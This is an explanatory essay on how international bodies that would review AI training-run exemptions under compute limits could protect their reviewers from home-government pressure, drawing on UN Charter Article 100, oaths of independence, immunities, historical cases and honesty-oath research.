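# Oaths, Immunities and Home-Government Pressure on International AI Reviewers

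## How a government can press its own national on a review body

International organisations rely on people who may have to decide against their own country. A weapons inspector may find a breach in one of her country's factories, and a UN investigator may write a report that embarrasses his own foreign ministry. States have been building protections for such people for about a century. *The international civil service* (Tavadian, 2024), a doctoral thesis by a lawyer who worked for the UN and NATO, traces the first formal version to the staff regulations that the League of Nations, the UN's forerunner, issued in 1922. Officials today must not take instructions from any government, and many sign an oath of independence. They are immune from legal process for what they say and do in their work. Organisations have also added rules to protect staff who report pressure or wrongdoing.

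The same protections would matter to an international agreement that limits the training of large AI systems. No such agreement is in force, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes the idea and asks whether companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance. The members of an independent body would all be citizens of some country, and some of their governments would badly want a particular finding.

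### Why a limit on training needs people to judge exceptions

A training run is any computation that adjusts an AI model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves, including both initial training and later fine-tuning. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is the number of arithmetic steps in a run. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

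Most proposals for a limit set a threshold on this scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these proposals. Four give a number, banning runs above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Three of those four also set a lower threshold, above which a run needs a licence or monitoring.

The strictest and most fully drafted of the four is the treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants governments to halt the race to AI far beyond human ability. The ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP. By the paper's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that line by mid-2025, so many organisations would have reason to ask for an exception.

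They would also have decent arguments for one. Scher and colleagues say that they would rather limit what a model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training, so the limit has to be on the number of operations instead. Such a limit will catch some harmless runs. The draft therefore lets a technical body, subject to a veto by the United States or China, authorise carve-outs for work that its head considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. These may include runs above the ban threshold. Runs below that threshold but at or above 10²² FLOP may start only after inspectors representing the United States and China have approved them in writing at the site. Either inspector can withhold approval or demand changes.

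An exemption request is an application to carry out a run the limit would otherwise forbid. A reviewer judges, for an international body, whether a proposed run may go ahead.

Instruments could do only part of a reviewer's job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, describes chips that log their own activity, taps on the cables between chips, and power sensors, all meant to check that a developer ran what it declared. Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Even if it did, Baker and colleagues note, proof that a model took fewer than a given number of operations would not show whether that limit serves its purpose, which needs separate analysis. When a developer requests an exemption, someone still has to judge whether a run above the limit is safe enough to allow.

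Governments have a reason to care what their nationals on a review body say. *The Closing Window* (2026) justifies international checking on the grounds that each state needs to be confident its rivals are complying too. Baker and colleagues add that a state restraining itself alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. With a lead that short, a government could gain a great deal if its company were allowed one large run, and lose as much if permission were refused.

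Tavadian observes that governments have little incentive to pressure the staff of bodies with technical mandates, such as the Universal Postal Union or the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, because these bodies seldom do anything controversial. A body that counts FLOP would probably face the kind of interference that political organisations do, even if its work looks technical, because its decisions would affect the security policy of its most powerful members.

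### Home, host and third states

Three kinds of government can put pressure on a reviewer, and they have different powers. For a Canadian who works at a review body's headquarters in Vienna and flies to Japan to inspect a data centre, Canada is the home government because she is its national. Austria is a host government because she works there, and so is Japan during the inspection. Every other country is a third state. A host government can arrest her, search her office or refuse her a visa. A third state has to act from a distance, for instance by freezing a bank account or barring her from entry.

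The home government's power differs because it lasts. She can leave Japan, and the organisation could move her out of Austria, but she remains Canadian. Canada still controls her passport and very likely her next job, and her parents may live there. A country's criminal law can often apply to its citizens abroad as well.

The rules for diplomats do not solve this, since they assume a sending state. A diplomat has immunity in the country where she is posted but remains answerable to the state that sent her. An international official, as Tavadian points out, has no sending state. Most international officials have only functional immunity, which covers words and acts in their official role. A few at the top have diplomatic immunity, which also covers nearly all private acts. Tavadian thinks it is a poor fit because these officials have no sending state with the power to try them.

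### Four kinds of reviewer

How much a home government can press a reviewer depends a good deal on the reviewer's legal position. International bodies use four arrangements, and an AI agreement could use any of them or combine them. The table shows the usual pattern, though organisations' statutes vary, most of all on pay.

| Kind of reviewer | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
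| Staff member | The head of the organisation, sometimes after governments have lobbied for a candidate | The organisation; for staff on loan, often the home employer | The head of the organisation; the home government can also end a loan |
| Expert on mission | The international body or official that sets the task | Usually nobody pays a salary; the organisation covers costs and the expert lives on another job | The body that set the task |
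| Nominee sitting in a personal capacity | A government nominates; member states elect or appoint | Often a fee from the organisation, beside a salary at home | Usually nobody before the term ends, except for serious cause; the home government can decline to nominate again |
| National inspector | The home government | The home government | The home government, at any time |

A staff member is an international civil servant who answers only to the organisation. An expert on mission works for the UN on a particular task without joining its staff. The best-known examples are the special rapporteurs who report on human rights. A nominee in a personal capacity gets the seat through a government's nomination but has no duty to represent that government. Members of the UN Human Rights Committee serve this way. The legal categories can overlap, and a nominee on a UN body may have the immunities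 of an expert on mission.

National inspectors, such as the American and Chinese ones in the draft by Scher and colleagues, openly represent their states, so Washington can properly tell its inspector to refuse approval. Such an inspector needs protection from the host government but hardly any from home. The other three kinds of reviewer are supposed to judge for themselves, so instructions from their home governments are a problem.

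Under an arrangement usually called secondment, a government lends an employee to an organisation for a fixed time and keeps a post for the person to return to. LSE's *National officials working for the commission display a surprising amount of independence* (2015), a blog post, describes how this works for national experts at the European Commission. The home employer goes on paying the salary, the Commission adds an allowance, and everyone generally assumes that the expert will go back. The experts formally work for the Commission, but the post describes them as having a double allegiance and as the group in which one would least expect to find independence.

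### The levers a home government holds

According to Tavadian, the purpose of independence is to ensure that officials lose nothing by honest work and gain nothing by dishonest work. The forms of pressure described below all undermine this, and each of the usual protections is meant to counter one or two of them.

| Lever | What the home government does | Protection aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tells the reviewer how to decide, or has a diplomat "explain" the national position | The duty to take no instructions; the oath of independence; the matching promise by states not to seek influence |
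| Pay | Stops a salary, tops one up, or taxes what the organisation pays | A salary from the organisation, free of national income tax |
| Promotion on return | Lets the reviewer understand that a good post is waiting, or that it no longer is | Limits on secondment |
| Recall | Ends a loan early or tries to withdraw a nominee | Fixed terms that only the organisation can cut short |
| Non-renewal | Lobbies against a new contract, or nominates someone else | Merit rules for contracts; an administrative tribunal, the court that hears staff complaints against their organisation; single terms |
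| Prosecution | Charges the reviewer over a vote, a report or a remark | Functional immunity |
| Travel papers | Cancels a passport or forbids the reviewer to leave the country | A travel document from the organisation, such as the UN's laissez-passer |
| Secrecy law | Treats what the reviewer told colleagues as a leak of state secrets | Functional immunity for official words; legal protection for the organisation's papers |
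| Pressure on family | Questions, dismisses or detains relatives at home | Channels for reporting pressure, and little else |

The first way a government can press its national is by giving instructions, and the law addresses this most directly. Tavadian finds that the ban on seeking or receiving instructions is one of the very few elements of independence common to all international organisations. Article 100 of the UN Charter contains the standard wording, and officials personally promise much the same thing in their oath.

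Several of the other levers work without any instruction. Someone who expects to return to a ministry in two years can work out which vote it would prefer without being told. Promotion on return is therefore very hard to police, because there may be no message to report and no act to forbid. Protection has to come earlier, in the rules about whom the body accepts and on what terms.

A government can also use money to press the organisation, which affects the reviewer indirectly. Tavadian describes governments that attach conditions to voluntary contributions, such as hiring their own nationals, and organisations that dare not refuse borrowed staff because they cannot do the work without them. A government cannot dismiss a staff member itself, but it can press the head of the organisation to do so. An administrative tribunal can hear her complaint against the organisation but has no authority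 over the government behind the decision. Nominees and experts on mission are not staff and usually have no such tribunal to go to.

Prosecution, travel papers, secrecy law and pressure on family do not depend on the reviewer's job, unlike the other kinds of pressure. They come from a state's ordinary power over its citizens, so the state can use them as easily against a well-paid permanent official as against a seconded one. Functional immunity is the main protection against criminal law. Tavadian argues that this immunity is meaningful only if states accept that the head of the organisation decides whether an act was official. The head can also waive the immunity in a given case.

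Secrecy law is a particular concern in AI because many of the people best able to judge a large training run will have worked in a government laboratory or defence programme and signed secrecy undertakings about what they learned there. A reviewer who explains to colleagues why a run worries her may be drawing on that knowledge. Her government would then have a legal complaint that looks legitimate, whatever the government's motive.

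Rules against retaliation, meaning harm done to someone for reporting pressure or wrongdoing, are meant to bring every form of government pressure in the table into the open. They usually bind the organisation's own managers, so they mostly do not cover harm done by a government.

Tavadian writes that member states have tried hundreds of times to influence the decisions and work of staff at the UN's various entities. This is a practitioner's estimate rather than a count, and it covers everything from hiring to policy, but it suggests that a review body should plan for pressure as a routine event.

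### A board of nine

To see how the protections differ, suppose that an international board rules on exemption requests. Its nine members are all nominees sitting in a personal capacity, and approval needs five votes. A developer asks to do a training run well above the limit, and its home government considers the run strategically valuable. Four members favour the request and five oppose it, so one changed vote would turn a refusal into an approval.

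Two of the five opponents are nationals of the applicant's state. The first is on leave from a national laboratory, which is keeping her post open. Her government can press her through the laboratory, which controls her post, the projects she hopes to lead when she returns, and her salary if she still draws one. She probably holds a security clearance too, so the government may also be able to use secrecy law against her. The second has no government job to return to, but the government can press him through his passport, its criminal law and his relatives at home. It can also decline to nominate him for another term.

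Neither of them represents the state, and both have promised to take no instructions from it. The other seven members also have home governments, some of which may be rivals of the applicant's state with just as strong an interest in keeping the answer no.

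## The duty to take no instructions: Article 100 of the UN Charter

Most international organisations copy their ban on government instructions from Article 100 of the UN Charter. Under paragraph 1, the Secretary-General and UN staff may not "seek or receive instructions" in their work from any government or other outside authority. They must also avoid conduct that might reflect on their position as officials responsible only to the organisation. Under paragraph 2, each member state promises to respect the international character of the staff's work and "not to seek to influence them" in it.

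The states' promise is wider than the officials' duty, since it covers influence as well as instructions. A diplomat who hints at what his government wants may break his state's promise, while the official who listens has done nothing wrong. "Receive" presumably means "accept", because officials cannot stop governments from sending them instructions. An official who asks her ministry for instructions breaks the rule even if the ministry never replies.

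The article names only the Secretary-General and the staff. Experts on mission and nominees, including the nine members of the board in the earlier example, need a separate clause.

### To whom each duty is owed

Read literally, Article 100 has officials, states and the organisation all owing duties to one another. Tavadian argues that officials and governments owe each other no direct duty. On his account, staff owe their independence to the organisation that employs them, and states owe their restraint to the organisation and to the other member states, which all suffer if one of them captures the staff.

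He reaches this conclusion by elimination. If national administrative law governed the relationship, courts in most democracies could enforce it, and a government could then put new pressure on an official by threatening her with legal action for failing in her duty. If international law governed it, the official would need rights of her own under that law, and individuals have these only in a few fields, such as human rights and investment protection.

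An official cannot sue a government for pressuring her. She reports the pressure to her organisation, which can protest on her behalf. This also protects her, since a government has no claim against her for being insufficiently neutral. But if the head of the organisation does not want to quarrel with that government, the organisation will not pursue her complaint.

The UN's leadership has not always described things this way. According to the UN's record of practice for the late 1980s, a Secretary-General told a General Assembly committee that independence implied "reciprocal rights and duties" between staff and member states. He was appealing for help as governments were arresting more UN officials, and was probably not making a point about who could sue. Tavadian's account fits enforcement better, because staff normally have no standing in national courts even to enforce their own immunities.

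### From river tolls to the League of Nations

For much of the nineteenth century, people who worked for international bodies routinely took orders from home. In 1804 France and the Holy Roman Empire replaced the many tolls on the Rhine with a single system, run by a joint administration with one director general and equal numbers of inspectors. One later writer compared the staff of such commissions to the crowd at a Paris railway station, international only because of who happened to be in it. By contrast, the Danube commission, which dates from 1856, could appoint its own staff from 1878, and its member states recognised them as international. But Tavadian finds that governments set up these early bodies to centralise their dealings and did not yet want a neutral go-between.

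*The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961) describes an early plan for the League of Nations that kept to the old pattern, with nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country. Eric Drummond, the British diplomat who became the League's first Secretary-General, instead divided the staff by subject and mixed nationalities within each section. Arthur Balfour, the British member of the League's Council, wrote in a 1920 report that staff, once appointed, were for the time being servants of the League only and that "their duties are not national but international." The League's staff regulations turned this principle into a ban on taking outside instructions, which the UN Charter later adopted almost word for word.

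The League's rules bound its staff, but as Tavadian points out, no League instrument bound member states to leave the staff alone. The historian Gram-Skjoldager, in *From the League of Nations to the United Nations*, describes how German and Italian officials at the League began taking directions from their foreign ministries and leaking information to Berlin and Rome in the late 1920s and early 1930s. The League responded in 1932 with an oath of loyalty, which again bound only the staff. In 1940 its second Secretary-General, the Frenchman Joseph Avenol, reacted to the German invasion of France by calling for cooperation with Hitler, which involved expelling all the British staff.

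This experience led to the second paragraph of Article 100. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly proposed the article in 1945, and the founding conference accepted it unanimously. A commission preparing the new organisation then considered whether governments should have to consent before the UN hired their nationals. Most member states rejected the idea because they thought it would let governments put pressure on the Secretary-General.

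### Hammarskjöld's answer to Khrushchev

Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, came under Soviet attack over the UN's operation in the Congo. In September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to the General Assembly replacing him with three people, representing the Western, socialist and neutral states, each of whom could in practice have blocked the other two. Khrushchev later told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men". Lippmann concluded that Moscow now believed no international official could be impartial. Hammarskjöld discussed the remark in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961. He did not vouch for Lippmann's interpretation, but said that many politicians, communist and non-communist, held the same view.

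Hammarskjöld distinguishes keeping out of political questions, as Drummond's staff mostly did, from dealing with them without letting national interests or ideology decide them. He holds that the Charter requires only the second kind of neutrality. Article 98 allows the Security Council and the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General political tasks, and Article 99 allows him to raise threats to peace on his own initiative. This is a sound reading of the Charter, but it does not address Khrushchev's doubt about whether anyone could meet the standard.

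Hammarskjöld then argues that officials cannot avoid controversial decisions, because governments agree on vague mandates and later disagree about what they mean. In July 1960 the Security Council told him to give the Congo's government military assistance. That government soon split into rival centres of authority, each with its own supporters among the member states. He could not wait for the Council to choose among them, since it might never agree and its resolution remained in force. This premise still holds, and it applies even more strongly to a reviewer of AI training runs, because an exemption request that nobody decides is in effect refused.

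Hammarskjöld's next premise is that an official has more than personal opinion to go on. The official can also draw on the principles of the Charter, international law, earlier resolutions, private talks with national missions, and advisory committees of governments with differing interests. These leave less to personal judgement, though he admits that enough remains to draw accusations of bias. They help more where there is more settled law. Hammarskjöld had the Charter and fifteen years of UN practice, while a new AI review body would start with no precedents, and perhaps with a test as loose as the safety judgement in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Some of his sources of guidance were also governments, whose influence Article 100 is supposed to limit. Consulting opposed governments together only reduces that problem.

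The rest, he says, is a matter of conscience. An official may have sympathies and ideals, but must know what they are and keep them out of his actions, as every judge has to. At a press conference two weeks later, he said more bluntly that there is no neutral man, but there can be "neutral action by the right kind of man".

This is the weakest step in the argument, because an official may sincerely believe that he has set his loyalties aside and be wrong. Courts add other safeguards to a judge's self-examination. Judges usually have secure tenure, give reasons for decisions that a higher court can overturn, and withdraw from cases in which they have a stake. Hammarskjöld seems to have seen that conscience needs support, because in the same lecture he defends permanent careers and wants officials on loan from governments to remain a minority. Some evidence suggests that circumstances matter.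 Tavadian reports a study of two UN humanitarian agencies by Valentina Mele and colleagues, who found that staff working outside their own country tended to lose their national perspective, while staff recruited locally were more open to local political pressure, even in clerical jobs.

Khrushchev could therefore be right that everyone has loyalties but wrong that nobody can act impartially. His claim was also partly self-fulfilling, because the Soviet Union lent its own employees to the UN and expected them to serve their own government, which ensured that they were not neutral. Three heads who can block one another would not produce impartial decisions either, because any disagreement would leave the default in place, which for an exemption request is refusal.

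Even so, the draft by Scher and colleagues, with its American and Chinese vetoes, is closer to Khrushchev's model than to Hammarskjöld's. That may suit two rivals who would not trust any expert the other called impartial. But either could veto a safe run because it would help the other.

### Instruction, lobbying and a national's own conviction

The Charter does not define "instruction". The table applies the wording of Article 100 to a staff reviewer at a body with the same clause. An outside observer could not tell the last two cases apart.

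| What happens | Has the reviewer broken her duty? | Has her home government broken its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| A diplomat tells her to approve a run and she ignores him | No | Yes |
| She asks her ministry which answer it would like | Yes, even if it does not reply | Not by her asking; yes if it tells her |
| Her government sends the whole body a signed paper arguing for approval | No | Probably not |
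| Nobody contacts her, but she votes as her government would like in the hope of a job | Yes, arguably, under the wider duty about conduct | Not unless it encouraged the hope |
| She agrees with her government after studying the evidence | No | No |

In a case from the late 1980s, a UN staff member gave colleagues an unofficial early version of a government's proposal without saying where it came from or asking his superiors. The Secretary-General found that he had let himself become an instrument of unauthorised communication between a delegation and the Secretariat, and censured him in writing, which was the mildest penalty available according to the United Nations summary. The UN's administrative tribunal upheld the censure, citing Article 100. The finding did not depend on any order from the government, and how he passed on the proposal mattered more than what it said. On this approach,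 a state may argue its case openly, but an official breaks the rule by passing it on without disclosing the source.

Pressure can also work without an order or a threat. The World Bank, whose founding treaty has a similar clause, used to rank countries on business regulation in a report called *Doing Business*. Investigators hired by the Bank reported in 2021 that Chinese officials had lobbied its leaders before one edition, saying that "if China's ranking improved everyone would be relieved". They also found that, after a dinner with a senior Chinese delegate, Kristalina Georgieva, then a senior Bank official, asked her team to look for changes in method that would stop China's score from falling. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, disputed the findings, and the Fund's board declared its full confidence in her. Tavadian argues that Georgieva and her colleagues had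 no reason to fear for themselves. Georgieva is Bulgarian, so the government concerned was not her own. Reviewers of training runs could face the same sort of request, for instance to change how a safety test is scored, which would be harder to spot than a changed vote.

The best-known case of an official siding with his own country concerns Wu Hongbo, a former Chinese diplomat who ran the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs as an under-secretary-general. On 26 April 2017 UN security officers made Dolkun Isa leave a UN forum on indigenous issues in New York. Isa campaigns from Germany for the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people in China. Human Rights Watch's *China's Rights Abuses Infect UN* (2017) reports that he was fully accredited. China Change's *China Fails in Its Gambit to Use the UN NGO Committee* (2018) reports that China had asked UN security to remove him for "security reasons"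 and had long called him a terrorist without substantiating the charge.

Wu later told Chinese state television that where China's sovereignty and security were concerned, "we will undoubtedly defend our country's interests". He also referred to ordering Isa's expulsion, as European Interest reported when a video of the broadcast surfaced. Some accounts date the remarks to 2018, but UNPO's *Former High-Ranking UN Official represented Chinese state interests at UN* (2019) dates them to 25 April 2019. UNPO is an association of unrepresented peoples, and Isa was its vice-president. Wu had left the UN by both dates.

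The published accounts quote no order from Beijing to Wu, and if he acted from conviction, he did not break Article 100's ban on taking instructions. The article's wider duty still applied to him, and his own words are the strongest evidence that he breached it. Tavadian treats the episode as a breach of impartiality, which is a separate duty in UN staff law. As a former official, Wu could no longer be censured or dismissed.

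The Secretary-General's 2017 report on reprisals against civil society listed the expulsion, but the UN kept Isa out again in 2018 until American and German diplomats intervened with a few days of the forum left. (Tavadian dates their protest to 2017, but this account follows China Change, which was writing within months of the events.) Human Rights Watch concludes that some UN officials resisted improper Chinese pressure and others gave in, as in Isa's case. Any public reply from the UN or the Chinese government to Wu's television remarks attracted little notice.

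One remedy for national bias is to bar reviewers from cases that involve their own country. On the nine-member board, which stands five to four against the request, this rule would remove two opponents who are from the applicant's state and are resisting their own government. The vote would then be four to three in favour. The request would still fail if approval needed five votes, but it would pass if approval needed only a majority of those sitting.

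### The same duty for weapons inspectors

Two treaties that created inspectorates contain versions of Article 100, and the differences matter for drafting an AI version. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Article VII of its Statute forbids the Director General and staff to take instructions from any source outside the agency, without singling out governments. That wording clearly covers pressure from a company, while the Charter's phrase "any other authority" is open to argument on this point. Article VII also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work, and member states promise not to try to influence staff. It places the Director General under the control of the Board of Governors, where governments can direct the agency collectively by vote.

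Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention names inspectors, along with the Director-General and other staff, both in its ban on taking outside instructions and in the states' promise not to influence them. It makes them responsible only to the convention's two governing bodies, the Conference and the Executive Council.

An AI agreement would need to combine these features, because the applicant for an exemption would often be a company and reviewers would see its trade secrets. The clause would also have to explicitly cover reviewers who are not staff, which neither treaty does.

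Leaving the clause out would be risky. Tavadian examined the statutes, staff rules and codes of conduct of 35 organisations and found a duty of independence in all of them, although a few lacked an express duty of loyalty, integrity or impartiality. He argues that independence may now be a general principle of law, which would apply even where a treaty does not mention it, but no court has settled the question.

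### When a state breaks its promise

Article 100 sets no penalty, so an organisation's first defence against a government's instructions is to refuse them. During the American investigations of UN staff in the early 1950s, the Secretary-General held that dismissing someone on a government's suspicion, without seeing the evidence, would amount to taking instructions. If the head of an organisation gives in and dismisses an official, the official's remaining recourse is the organisation's administrative tribunal.

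The next remedy after refusal is publicity. In the late 1980s the Secretary-General reported every year to the General Assembly on arrests of staff, national taxes on their salaries and limits on their travel, and the Assembly passed resolutions calling on states to respect staff immunities. In 1987 the heads of the UN agencies went further. They agreed that in clear violations where an official was under arrest and the employing organisation could not meet its obligations to him, the Secretary-General should ask the agencies to suspend all but humanitarian work in the country holding him. This sanction applied only to arrests and had force only against states that needed the programmes, so it would have had little effect on the United States or China.

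If Tavadian is right that states also owe the duty to one another, another member state can complain too. A rival of the applicant's state would have a strong reason to do so, but its complaint would be easy to dismiss as political, and it may be pressuring its own nationals on the same board.

Most of the burden falls on the head of the organisation, who may need the offending government's support. Each permanent member of the Security Council can veto the choice of a Secretary-General. Hammarskjöld notes that the founding conference rejected a three-year term because it might impair the independence of the office. But the Charter does not prevent a Secretary-General from seeking a second term, which again requires the permanent members' votes.

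## What an oath of independence binds a reviewer to

Article 100 of the UN Charter binds UN staff whether or not they have read it. Each of them must also sign a personal promise to much the same effect, usually called the oath of office. An earlier edition of the staff regulations let staff choose whether to swear, undertake, affirm or promise. Today they all "solemnly declare and promise", with no religious wording.

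The United Nations (2016) published the declaration with an official commentary. The Secretary-General or a representative witnesses the declaration, and the organisation puts it in the staff member's file. Staff who return after a break of more than three months normally sign a new one. The United Nations (2024) listed no substantive change to the declaration when it revised its staff regulations.

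### The staff declaration, clause by clause

Staff begin by promising to carry out their functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience". The commentary links loyalty to the UN's objectives and purposes. Discretion corresponds to a staff rule against passing on unpublished information learned at work. A reviewer who told her ministry what a foreign developer had disclosed in an exemption request would break the promise of discretion even if she voted honestly. Conscience is vaguer, and a tribunal would struggle to find anyone in breach of it.

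They also promise, in the broadest part of the declaration, to regulate their conduct "with the interests of the United Nations only in view". Tavadian quotes the advisory board that wrote the first standards of conduct for international officials in 1954. The board concluded from this promise that officials must put their private interests second and avoid positions where those interests conflict with the organisation's. A reviewer who votes as her government would like because she hopes for a job therefore breaks her promise, even if nobody has told her how to vote, though her vote would only arguably breach Article 100.

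Staff then promise "not to seek or accept instructions" about their duties from any government or other outside source. This wording is clearer than the Charter's, which has "receive" instead of "accept" and "any other authority" instead of "other source", a term that plainly includes companies. The promise covers only instructions about official duties, so a reviewer can still obey her government as a taxpayer or a driver.

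A final paragraph adds a promise to respect the Staff Regulations and Rules, including all their provisions on gifts, outside jobs and conflicts of interest.

The oath doesn't require reviewers to renounce a nationality or stop caring about their country. A separate staff rule lets staff work closely with a government under an agreement between that government and the UN. An inspector at a data centre could work beside the host government's engineers every day, as long as she took no orders from them about her findings.

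### Experts, judges and commissioners

Experts on mission make a shorter declaration, which appears in the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002). It contains the same promises about loyalty, the UN's interests and outside instructions, but omits the words "as an international civil servant" and the paragraph on the Staff Regulations, because experts are not staff. The UN sends experts their own short set of regulations with their mission papers, which matters because UN bodies appoint some of them without a contract.

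The same regulations accept that most experts work part-time, and allow them to hold other jobs that are compatible with the mission. An expert who could profit from a decision through a stake in a company must sell the stake or withdraw from the matter. The board member on leave from a national laboratory could therefore sign the declaration in good faith, but it does not settle whether her post there is compatible with her role, which is a matter of judgement.

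Judges of the International Court of Justice promise in open court to act honourably, faithfully, impartially and conscientiously. The promise does not mention governments or instructions. The Court's Statute protects their independence mainly by other means. A judge can be removed only if the other judges unanimously agree, and no judge ever has been.

The EU treaties require members of the European Commission to give a solemn undertaking, which they do at the EU's Court of Justice, to respect their obligations during and after their term. These include acting with integrity and discretion when accepting later appointments or benefits. If a commissioner breaches these obligations, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court to compulsorily retire that person or take away their pension rights. A similar rule for AI reviewers would address the risk that a government keeps a good post waiting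 for a reviewer who helps it.

In practice, the EU has been lenient. In 2006 the Court found that Édith Cresson, a former French prime minister, had breached her obligations as a commissioner by favouring an acquaintance for a job. It let her keep her full pension because it considered the finding a sufficient penalty. In 2016 the Commission's ethics committee criticised former Commission president José Manuel Barroso's judgement in joining the bank Goldman Sachs, but found no breach.

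UN staff face ordinary discipline. Under the United Nations' *Disciplinary measures*, failing to meet staff obligations may amount to misconduct. Experts face much lighter penalties.

| Who makes the promise | Before whom | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| UN staff member | The Secretary-General or a representative | Disciplinary measures, up to dismissal |
| UN expert on mission | The Secretary-General or a representative | The Secretary-General or the appointing body can end the assignment or admonish the expert |
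| Judge of the International Court of Justice | The Court, in public | Removal, if all the other judges agree |
| European commissioner | The EU's Court of Justice | Compulsory retirement, or loss of pension or other benefits |

An expert who breaches the declaration may lose only an unpaid task, and one who has already finished may lose nothing. The duty of secrecy continues after the mission, but the United Nations admits that it is hard to enforce. In its commentary, the United Nations suggests that it could at least put a note on the person's file so that they are not engaged again.

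### Why the League added a declaration in 1932

The League of Nations had barred its staff from taking outside instructions for ten years, through its staff regulations, before it required a personal declaration. The 1932 text, which Gram-Skjoldager reproduces, is almost the same as the first paragraph of the declaration UN staff sign today. The League was responding to German and Italian officials who took orders from home while their governments complained that the Secretariat had become too independent and powerful.

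Italy could put legal as well as informal pressure on its nationals. Accounts of the League usually cite an Italian law of 1927 that required citizens to get their government's permission before working for an international organisation, and to leave if the government told them to. Germany went further in August 1934, when it made its civil servants swear obedience to Hitler personally. An official on leave from a German ministry could not have kept both that oath and the League's. Few officials faced this conflict, because Germany had announced in October 1933 that it was leaving the League.

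The League's declaration was a weak answer to pressure from home governments. According to Gram-Skjoldager, only new officials had to sign it, so it may never have bound the people whose conduct prompted it. It also could not release an Italian official from Italian law. It mainly made clear what the League expected of officials who joined later.

### What a promise adds to a rule

The declaration adds very little to what the Charter and the staff rules already forbid UN staff to do. One staff regulation repeats the declaration's ban on seeking or accepting instructions almost word for word. An organisation could therefore discipline a staff member for breaking these rules even if they had never signed the declaration.

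A reviewer who has signed cannot plausibly claim not to have known the rule. This helps most with experts and nominees, who may come from a university or a ministry and have never read a staff manual.

A declaration can also be a public commitment. Judges make theirs in public, so any government that later pressures a judge knows what the judge has promised. A UN staff member's declaration goes into a file that few people will read. An AI review body could easily copy the judges' practice by having its members make their declarations at a public session attended by the states that nominated them.

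The promise may be most useful as a reason to give when refusing. Suppose a diplomat tells a reviewer that her country needs this training run. If she answers that she thinks the run is unsafe, he can argue with her or call her disloyal. If she answers that she and every other member have promised in writing not to take instructions, she does not have to defend her patriotism. The diplomat can still threaten her, but he can no longer pretend his request is ordinary.

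### A secret breach and a contrary law

If a reviewer telephones her ministry, asks which answer it wants and votes accordingly, her vote looks the same as an honest one. The organisation cannot punish a call it does not know about, so the declaration can influence her only through her conscience or her fear of discovery. If the call is discovered, her signed declaration makes the case against her simpler.

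A reviewer's national law may require citizens to help their government when it asks. The declaration has no exception for instructions given by statute, so within the organisation she must refuse. Her promise would probably be no defence in a court at home, because the judge would apply national law and she could not normally rely on her state's own promise under Article 100. The United Nations staff regulations do not resolve the conflict. Under them, immunity does not excuse an official from obeying the law of the country she is in, and the Secretary-General decides whether immunity applies.

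States can remove this kind of conflict by agreeing in advance to give way. The United Nations' *Duties, Obligations and Privileges*, an introduction for new staff, lists the suspension of any national service obligations among their privileges. The suspension rests on a 1946 treaty, although some states withheld it from their own citizens. A reviewer cannot get the same result just by signing a declaration, because her promise binds her but does not change her government's laws.

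Her remaining choices are to refuse and risk prosecution, comply and break her oath, or resign. Resigning would leave the nine-member board split four to four, so the request would still lack the five votes it needs. But her government could then nominate someone more cooperative for the empty seat.

### Do oaths make people more honest?

Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University and colleagues compared 21 honesty oaths in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) describes the design. More than 21,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States earned money on online tasks and then reported their earnings, on which they owed 35 per cent tax. They could under-report without penalty. Most made one of the oaths during the experiment, and a control group made none.

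About a quarter of participants under-reported, and almost a third of those claimed to have earned nothing. Eleven oaths had no effect, and the other ten reduced cheating. The best cut the share of tax lost from 21 to 11.6 per cent. Aarhus University's *Can honesty oaths curb dishonesty?*, which summarises a preprint of the study, reports a sample of 21,506 and gains in tax compliance of 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points from the ten effective oaths. The top of that range is slightly less than Young's figures imply for the best oath. The 44 researchers who proposed and evaluated the oaths failed to predict which would work best, as did laypeople.

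The content mattered a great deal. Oaths about being an honest person, or about honesty and trust in society, generally failed. The most effective oath had people promise to report their income from that particular task honestly. Others worked by presenting honesty as all or nothing, or by naming a specific consequence of cheating, such as less money for the Red Cross. Timing made little difference, though oaths did slightly better immediately before people reported their income. The best oath also worked better when participants typed it out instead of ticking a box.

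The UN declaration partly meets this standard. "Loyalty, discretion and conscience" resembles the wording that failed, but the promise not to seek or accept instructions is more specific. The timing is also poor, because a reviewer might sign on her first day and face her hardest vote four years later.

Other experiments suggest smaller or less certain effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* combines several studies and reports a small standardised effect of 0.13. The odds of cheating were about a fifth lower with an oath. This effect was considerably weaker than earlier meta-analyses had found, and in one of the studies the oath increased dishonesty. The article notes that some previous work, especially in real settings, had found no evidence that oaths help. The IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) also describes the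 research on business oaths, such as the Dutch bankers' oath, as mixed.

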